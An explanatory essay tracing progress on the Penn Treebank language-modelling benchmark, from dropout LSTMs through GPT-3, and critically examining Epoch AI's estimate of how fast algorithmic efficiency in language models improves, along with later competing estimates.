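Neural networks can easily overfit a text this small, learning chance patterns in the training data that don't help with new sentences. Zaremba, Sutskever and Vinyals (2014), in *Recurrent Neural Network Regularization*, reduced this with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it can't rely too heavily on any one part. They used LSTMs, recurrent networks with memory cells that can hold information over many words. Earlier attempts at dropout had disrupted this memory, so Zaremba and his colleagues didn't apply it to the connections from one word to the next. Their best LSTM without dropout, with 200 units per layer, scored 114.5. With dropout they could use 1,500 units per layer, and the score fell to 78.4. Averaging 38 such networks lowered it to 68.7.

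Newer designs each seemed to improve on the LSTM. A "recurrent highway network" reached 65.4, and a design found by a program that tried thousands of candidates reached 62.4. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, suspected that some of these gains came from better settings rather than better designs. They gave each design the same number of parameters and used an automatic tuner to choose settings such as the learning rate and amount of dropout. With 24 million parameters, the standard LSTM scored 58.3, the design found by the program 59.7 and the highway network 62.2.

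Melis and colleagues' LSTM scored 20 points better than Zaremba's, although it was much smaller. *Perplexity (lower is better) of Neural Language Models* (2018), a list of published scores, lists Zaremba's large LSTM as having 66 million parameters. Besides tuning the network, Melis and colleagues used the same word representations for input and output and a newer form of dropout. The score worsened to 63.2 without the shared representations and to 64.5 without the newer dropout.

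Melis and colleagues also measured how much scores varied by chance. Retraining the same model from different random starting points changed perplexity by about 0.4, and they concluded that a gap of 1.0 between models was reliable. By that standard, the LSTM's 1.4-point lead over the design found by search is real but small. On WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles about twice the size, the lead was 3.9 points. The search had picked its design using scores on the treebank text, so the design may have overfitted to that benchmark, though they wanted more tests before concluding that.

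Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck*, found a limit in the last step of most neural language models. These models describe the context with a list of *d* numbers, typically a few hundred, compare it with a similar list for each word in the vocabulary, and turn the resulting scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. In a table of log-probabilities with a row for every context and a column for every word, each row is therefore a combination of at most about *d* basic patterns. Yang and colleagues suspected that English needs far more. Their model averages several softmax distributions, which removes the limit because the logarithm of an average is not a simple combination of the original scores.

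The new output step lowered perplexity from 57.3, for an LSTM by Stephen Merity and colleagues, to 54.4. Dynamic evaluation then lowered it to 47.7, a larger improvement. *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models* (2017) had already used the method to lower the perplexity of Merity's LSTM from 57.3 to 51.1. The method probably helps because newspaper articles repeat names and topics.

The lowest score in NLP-progress's table comes from *Circling Back to Recurrent Models of Language* (Melis, 2022). Its modified LSTM, trained for about 400 passes through the text, scored 47.9, or 42.9 with dynamic evaluation.

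| Model | Main source of the gain | Training text | Perplexity | With dynamic evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zaremba and colleagues, 2014 | Dropout in a large LSTM | This text only | 78.4 | – |
| Melis and colleagues, 2017 | Careful tuning of a standard LSTM | This text only | 58.3 | – |
| Yang and colleagues, 2017 | Several softmaxes | This text only | 54.4 | 47.7 |
| Melis, 2022 | Better training, modified LSTM | This text only | 47.9 | 42.9 |
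| GPT-2, 2019 | Pretraining | Other text | about 35.8 | – |
| GPT-3, 2020 | Larger-scale pretraining | Other text | 20.5 | – |

### Models pretrained on other text

The last two rows of the table differ from the rest because OpenAI tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 zero-shot, without training them on the benchmark's training sections. It trained both models on large collections of text, mostly from the web. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports a perplexity of 20.50 for the largest GPT-3 model, an improvement of 15 points on the previous record. That is consistent with the figure of about 35.8 usually given for GPT-2.

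GPT-3 was trained on vastly more English, so these scores don't show that its design learns better from a given amount of text than an LSTM does. Melis could report 42.9 as a record two years after GPT-3's 20.5 because the record covered only models trained on the benchmark's own text.

With pretrained models, the test text may also have been in the training data, a problem called contamination. The GPT-3 paper left out four Wikipedia-based benchmarks because its training data contained all of them, and the One Billion Word benchmark because the data contained much of it. It kept the treebank text because that text predates the modern internet. This is weak evidence against contamination, because although the articles are from 1989, Mikolov's package had been on the web for years by 2020, and others could have posted copies. Contamination would make 20.5 look better than it should, but the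 paper's brief discussion doesn't show whether there was any.

### Exhausted or abandoned?

A benchmark is saturated when the best scores are so close to the limit that it can no longer distinguish good models from better ones. The limit for accuracy is at most 100%, but the limit for perplexity depends on how unpredictable the text is. Even a model that assigned the true probability to every next word would have a perplexity above 1, because writers can often choose among several next words.

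Nobody knows that limit for this text. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model's cross-entropy loss gives only an upper bound on the text's true unpredictability. Human guessing doesn't establish the limit either. Claude Shannon's experiments with people suggested about 1 bit per character of English. GPT-3's perplexity of 20.5 is 4.36 bits per word, or roughly 0.8 bits per character if a word and the space after it take up five and a half characters. That is already below Shannon's figure, although the simplified text is probably easier to predict than the English Shannon used.

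The scores suggest that models could still improve on the benchmark. The cross-entropy loss fell by 0.50 between Zaremba's model in 2014 and Yang's in 2017, but by only 0.11 over the next five years. That slowdown looks like saturation, but GPT-3's loss was 0.74 lower than that of Melis's 2022 model, a bigger gap than all the progress from Zaremba to Melis. Unless contamination explains most of that gap, a good deal of the test text was still predictable, and the other models had not learned enough English to predict it. Their training text, at under a million words, may have been too small for them to do so.

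The small training text also affected which designs scored best. Transformers, the type of network behind GPT-3, do relatively badly on it. Transformer-XL scored 54.5, compared with 47.9 for Melis's recurrent model of the same size. On the much larger WikiText-103, NLP-progress lists 18.3 for a large Transformer-XL and 29.2 for the best LSTM-based model. The models on that list differ in size and amount of tuning, but a researcher who relied on the treebank text alone could easily have chosen the wrong design.

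Results on the 10,000-word version sometimes held up in other tests. Mikolov and colleagues found that recurrent networks kept their advantage over 5-grams when both were trained on 37 million words, and that they reduced speech recognition errors as well as perplexity. But a small speech experiment by Roark had already suggested that more data could outweigh a better model. Roark's parser, trained on a million words, got 15.1% of words wrong, compared with 16.5% for a trigram model trained on the same text. A trigram model with 40 million words of training text and a larger vocabulary got 13.7% wrong.

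Missing punctuation and capitals were probably a lesser problem. They made the task less realistic, and NLP-progress describes WikiText-2 as a more realistic replacement. But models appear in almost the same order on its lists for the two datasets, so the Penn Treebank's heavier preprocessing seems to have changed the ranking very little. The Penn Treebank's small size was a stronger reason to switch to other benchmarks. The One Billion Word benchmark has 829 million tokens and 793,471 distinct words, though its sentences are in random order, so a model can't use context from earlier sentences. WikiText-103 has 267,735 distinct words and keeps whole articles together.

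Pretraining then removed much of the reason to train on any of these datasets. Once models could learn from a large part of the web, few researchers needed to know how well they would do if trained on only a million words of 1989 newspaper text. The benchmark declined more because researchers lost interest in it than because models had reached the limit of what it could measure.

Researchers have also used the test text to check whether compression has damaged a model. The 2022 paper "GPTQ" introduces a method for storing a language model's weights with fewer bits, and compares perplexity before and after compression on several texts, including this one. A large rise means that the model predicts less well. The lowest possible perplexity doesn't matter here, because the test compares two versions of the same model. Contamination also matters less, but it could still distort the comparison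 if compression affects memorised passages differently from new ones.

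## Epoch's estimate of algorithmic progress

Researchers stopped competing on the 10,000-word version, but they left a long record of published scores on one fixed text. The research group Epoch AI used that record, together with scores on two sets of Wikipedia articles, to estimate how much less compute a language model needs each year to reach a given perplexity (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024, *Algorithmic progress in language models*). Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Effective compute is that number multiplied by the gain in efficiency since a reference year, so a new method that reaches the same perplexity with half the operations doubles effective compute.

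Newer models usually have both better methods and more compute, so the team needed scores from models of many sizes and dates to separate the two effects.

### The data

The team collected about 410 models from 226 papers and tested 25 models itself. The analysis needed each model's perplexity on the test text, publication date, number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and training text size, and the team had all four for 231 models. The models date from 2012 to 2023, and their scores are for the Penn Treebank, WikiText-2 or WikiText-103. Ho and colleagues don't break down the 231 by benchmark when they describe the data, so it is unclear how much the treebank scores influenced the result.

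The main analysis uses at most three models from any one paper, a limit that removed about 50 more models. The team also left out models it expected to respond differently to scale, including those with a cache and those whose designs were found by automated search.

### The equation

The analysis starts from a scaling law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022. It relates the cross-entropy loss *L* to the number of parameters *N* and the number of tokens in the training text *D*:

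*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

*E* is the loss that would remain even with an unlimited model and unlimited data. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from having finite data. Ho and colleagues let both of these terms shrink with time as well:

*L* = *E* + (*A*/*N*ᵅ) × *e*^(−*at*) + (*B*/*D*ᵝ) × *e*^(−*bt*)

Here *t* is the number of years since the reference year, and *a* and *b* are the yearly rates of improvement. A model published later can therefore have a lower loss than an older one with the same *N* and *D*. The team compared about 90 versions of this equation by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its loss from the others. Its preferred version sets *E* to zero and gives each benchmark its own *A* and *B*, because some texts are harder to predict than others. The exponents and yearly rates are the same for all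 three benchmarks.

The published coefficients are:

| Coefficient | Estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| α (effect of more parameters) | 0.083 | 0.058 to 0.102 |
| *a* (yearly gain on the parameter term) | −0.001 | −0.032 to 0.017 |
| β (effect of more data) | 0.030 | 0.020 to 0.050 |
| *b* (yearly gain on the data term) | 0.038 | 0.017 to 0.082 |

Doubling the data divides the data term by 2ᵝ, and *t* years of better algorithms divide it by *e*^(*bt*). The two are equal when *bt* = β ln 2, so the doubling time for data efficiency is:

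*t* = (0.030/0.038) × ln 2 = 0.55 years, or 6.6 months

That is 1.83 doublings a year. The same calculation for parameters gives −0.02 doublings a year, meaning parameters became very slightly less useful, though the interval for *a* easily includes zero. Training compute is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, so the two rates add up to 1.81 doublings a year. The doubling time for effective compute is still 6.6 months.

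Ho and colleagues report a median doubling time of 6.1 months, with a 90% interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. They took the median from fits of the equation to 100 random resamples of the data, so it may differ from the result given by the coefficients above. At that rate, the compute needed to reach a given perplexity falls by a factor of 3.9 each year.

The estimate depends heavily on the small value of β. For the treebank, the data term is about 2.67 at the smallest dataset size in the reference year. A year of progress lowers it to 2.57, which cuts perplexity by a little under 10%. Doubling the training text lowers it only to 2.61. Because extra data helps so little in this equation, a modest yearly fall in perplexity corresponds to a large reduction in compute. With *b* fixed at 0.038, moving β across its interval changes the doubling time for data from 4.4 to 10.9 months.

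### How uncertain is it?

Other versions of the equation fit almost as well but produce different estimates. Across all of them, the median doubling time is 7.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months. Over that interval, the yearly gain in training efficiency from better algorithms ranges from 1.4 times to more than 130 times. Ho and colleagues are sceptical of the very fast end.

The abstract of the March 2024 preprint gives a much narrower interval of 5 to 14 months, as does Epoch AI's summary of the work. Most of the difference arises because the preprint's interval is a 95% interval for the preferred equation alone, while the final paper's interval covers all the versions. For the preferred equation, the 95% interval widened from 4.5–14.3 months to 2.4–14.8 months after the team corrected errors in the data. Across versions, the interval widened from 1.5–17.6 months to 0.9–24.6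 months, partly because the team took one fit from each type of equation instead of pooling the ten best fits.

### Compute contributed more

At one doubling every 7.5 months, algorithmic efficiency doubled 14.4 times between 2014 and 2023, a gain of about 22,000-fold. Physical training compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, physical compute accounts for nearly three fifths of that growth.

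Ho and colleagues also divided the improvement between particular pairs of models using Shapley values, a method from game theory. They changed one factor at a time from the old model's value to the new one's, and averaged each factor's contribution over every possible order of changes. Between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3, parameters account for 50% of the improvement, data for 26% and better algorithms for 24%. Between a 2018 transformer and GPT-3, algorithms account for only 7%. Overall, they attribute 60–95% of the improvement to scaling and 5–40% to algorithms.

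The share from algorithms fell because spending on compute grew faster. The team tested for a change in the rate of algorithmic progress at several dates and found no clear slowdown.

### Different training texts

Researchers usually trained early models only on the benchmark's own training sections, but pretrained many later ones on large collections of other text. Some of the apparent algorithmic progress between the two groups could therefore come from the change of training text. Ho and colleagues expect the effect to be minor because, they say, most of their models are pretrained. That is hard to reconcile with one of their analyses, in which 127 of the 230 models are not transformers. Most of those 127 are recurrent networks, which researchers commonly trained on the benchmark text alone.

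They also sorted the models by which parts of the benchmark each had trained on. About 85% had trained on its training sections but not its test text, 2% on neither, and 13% on both. Using only the 85% gives a doubling time of 5.7 months. This deals with contamination but only partly answers the objection, because the 85% includes both models trained on those sections alone and models pretrained on a huge collection that happens to contain them.

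The choice of training text can greatly affect perplexity. In one experiment the paper cites, adding Wikipedia and other high-quality sources to a fixed amount of pretraining text lowered perplexity on WikiText from 8.27 to 5.59. At the estimated 10% a year, that is more than three years of progress. The paper acknowledges that the equation cannot separate the effect of better data from that of better use of data.

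### Tokenization and evaluation

Some later models predict pieces of words, which changes the perplexity even if the predictions are equally good. Suppose a model gives a word a probability of 1/64. If the word is one token, its perplexity is 64. If the model splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/8, the word's probability is still 1/64, but the perplexity per token is 8. Ho and colleagues cite a case in which switching to pieces of words lowered an LSTM's perplexity by about 30%, with no other change to the design.

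To test this, they added a term for vocabulary size, which gave a doubling time of 5.5 months. They also point out that most models tested on the same benchmark use a similar vocabulary, about 10,000 tokens for the treebank. This reply is more convincing for the treebank than their reply about training text, because the 10,000-word version was meant to give models a shared vocabulary. Each benchmark also has its own constants, so differences between benchmarks do not count as progress.

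Other changes in testing, such as longer contexts, could bias the result in the same direction. Longer contexts give a model more words to predict from, and the team roughly calculates that the yearly reduction in loss from them could be 10–60% as large as the reduction from algorithmic progress. However, the team regards longer contexts as partly an algorithmic achievement.

### Repeated passes through the text

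The main analysis sets *D* to the size of the training text, regardless of how many times the model trains on it. Melis's 2022 LSTM made about 400 passes over the treebank, so counting only one would understate its training compute by a factor of about 400. Some of the improvement on small texts may therefore come from extra training that the equation does not count.

Counting every token the model sees gives a doubling time of 3.0 months, with a 95% interval of 0.9 to 22.0. This estimate excludes about 100 models for which the number of passes over the training text is unknown. Assuming one pass for those models gives 1.7 months, with an interval of −7.3 to 20.2, which is consistent with no progress. Giving less weight to each further pass yields 3.4 or 5.8 months, depending on how those models are treated. Ho and colleagues chose to use the size of the training text instead, for simplicity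 and because repeated passes help less and less.

### Algorithms and scale grew together

Newer models tend to be larger. If algorithms and model size had always advanced in step, it would be impossible to separate their contributions to the improvement. They advanced together closely enough to make the estimates noisy, which Ho and colleagues give as one reason for their wide intervals.

Across 1,000 resamples, a high value for one yearly rate, *a*, usually comes with a low value for the other, *b*, so it is unclear from the data whether newer algorithms use parameters or training text more efficiently. The combined rate, *a* + *b*, is steadier and was positive in 95% of the resamples. The team's estimate of progress without transformers used only about half the data, and its 90% interval ran from −11.7 to 8.0 months.

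Here are the main variations on the preferred equation:

| Version | Median doubling time (months) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred equation | 6.1 | 3.3 to 11.3 |
| Only models trained on the training sections, not the test text | 5.7 | 1.7 to 12.6 |
| Vocabulary size added | 5.5 | 2.6 to 11.8 |
| Remaining loss *E* estimated | 5.4 | 2.4 to 10.8 |
| Results from the same paper treated as correlated | 4.5 | 1.5 to 9.9 |

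The medians are close, but all these versions use much the same data and assumptions, so they could share a bias. The check on *E* is especially weak. The estimated remaining loss is zero for WikiText-103 and 0.21 for the treebank (a perplexity of only 1.2). For WikiText-2 it is below zero, which is impossible. The team says it had trouble getting plausible values for this term.

### No 22,000-fold saving in the data

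No newer model in the dataset matches an older one while using 22,000 times less compute, or even 10,000 times less. Ho and colleagues say they would not expect to see such a case, because early researchers probably did not train models with enough compute to allow so large a reduction. But they say their work gives no compelling evidence that modern methods could make an extremely small model perform like a much larger one.

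Epoch also looked directly for smaller savings in compute by finding later models that matched the perplexity of a particular earlier one. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM halved every 11.7 months, and for another transformer, ALiBi, it halved every 16.6 months. Both figures are within the wide interval for all versions of the equation, as the paper notes, but outside the preferred equation's interval of 3.3 to 11.3 months. The comparison is weak evidence because it uses few models and depends on which one serves as the reference, but it gives some reason to prefer the slower half of the range.

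### Gains that depend on scale

A single figure for efficiency makes most sense if a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a hypothetical counterexample, a method that halves the compute needed at about 10¹⁵ operations but cuts it a thousand-fold at 10²⁵. If the saving grows smoothly between those points, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the saving by about 1.9. If training compute grew 4.1-fold a year, efficiency would then rise by 46% a year without any new inventions.

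Gundlach and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* that most of the measured progress may depend on scale. The yearly rate that Ho and colleagues report may really be a rate per increase in compute, which looks steady over time because compute has grown steadily. In Forethought's summary of the argument, a handful of scale-dependent methods produced the vast majority of the apparent gains. The main one was the move from LSTMs to transformers, whose advantage grows with scale, according to the commentary *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Another was the 2022 correction to how developers divided compute between parameters and data. Ho and colleagues estimate that this correction reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.25 at the scale of GPT-2 and 1.6 at the scale of Google's much larger PaLM.

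The treebank scores support part of this criticism. Transformer-XL did worse than a recurrent model on the treebank, but a large version easily beat the best LSTM on WikiText-103. Ho and colleagues estimate the transformer's overall advantage at 9.6-fold for a training run of 10²⁵ operations and 8.4-fold for one a thousand times smaller, so in their equation the advantage barely depends on scale. Their estimate could be reasonable for large models but badly wrong for models trained on the treebank.

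### Newer estimates

*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year, doubling every 4.6 months. It combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale of capability, instead of using perplexity on a fixed text. This allows comparisons between models that were never tested on the same benchmarks, and it avoids relying on old benchmarks that have become too easy. The estimate is higher than the 2024 median but within the preferred equation's interval.

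Part of the increase probably comes from a change in what was measured. The 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, while scores on mathematics or programming tests also benefit from later stages such as reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Sixfold progress in capability is therefore compatible with threefold progress in pretraining.

The choice of reference model can change the result even more. The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives a rate ten times higher still. One reader objected that this depended mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely thought to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Later models could match these with far less compute, but much of that reduction came from the earlier models' inefficiency. The post measures how little compute others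 need to catch up with the most capable models, while most earlier work tried to measure improvement in the most efficient ones.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, goes further than either Epoch paper, writing that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training, including some that were the most capable available. Kaplan's claim seems to contradict the 60–95% that Ho and colleagues attributed to scaling, but the two statements differ in three ways.

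The estimates cover different years, and algorithms' share depends on how fast compute is growing. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year and training compute grows 4.1-fold, algorithms supply 44% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. If developers then stop increasing the compute in each training run, the share rises to 100%, even though algorithms are improving no faster.

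Figures from Kaplan's charts, which the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 published in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), show that capability can rise without any change in pretraining loss. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, all had a loss of 0.279, but their scores on Anthropic's combined capability index rose from 130 to 140.5. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower index score (137 against 149). An estimate based on perplexity would miss the improvements that put o3 ahead.

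Kaplan's statement is about the compute used in a model's own training run. Developers also use compute to run experiments and generate training data, and Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Some of what counts as algorithmic progress in the final run therefore took a lot of compute to discover.

Pretraining loss has been falling faster. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's losses on a fixed sample of its own code and proposed perplexity as a measure for comparing developers. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. A trend in loss over time does not separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more compute, which is why Ho and colleagues needed each model's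 size and training data. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) also raises the problem of tokenization, because OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and the published scores may not correct for the change.

Kaplan's figures do not answer the question that Gundlach and colleagues raised, because compute could have grown considerably from one Claude model to the next while staying under 10²⁶ operations. To find out whether efficiency would keep improving without that growth, researchers would need to test old and new methods at the same series of scales.
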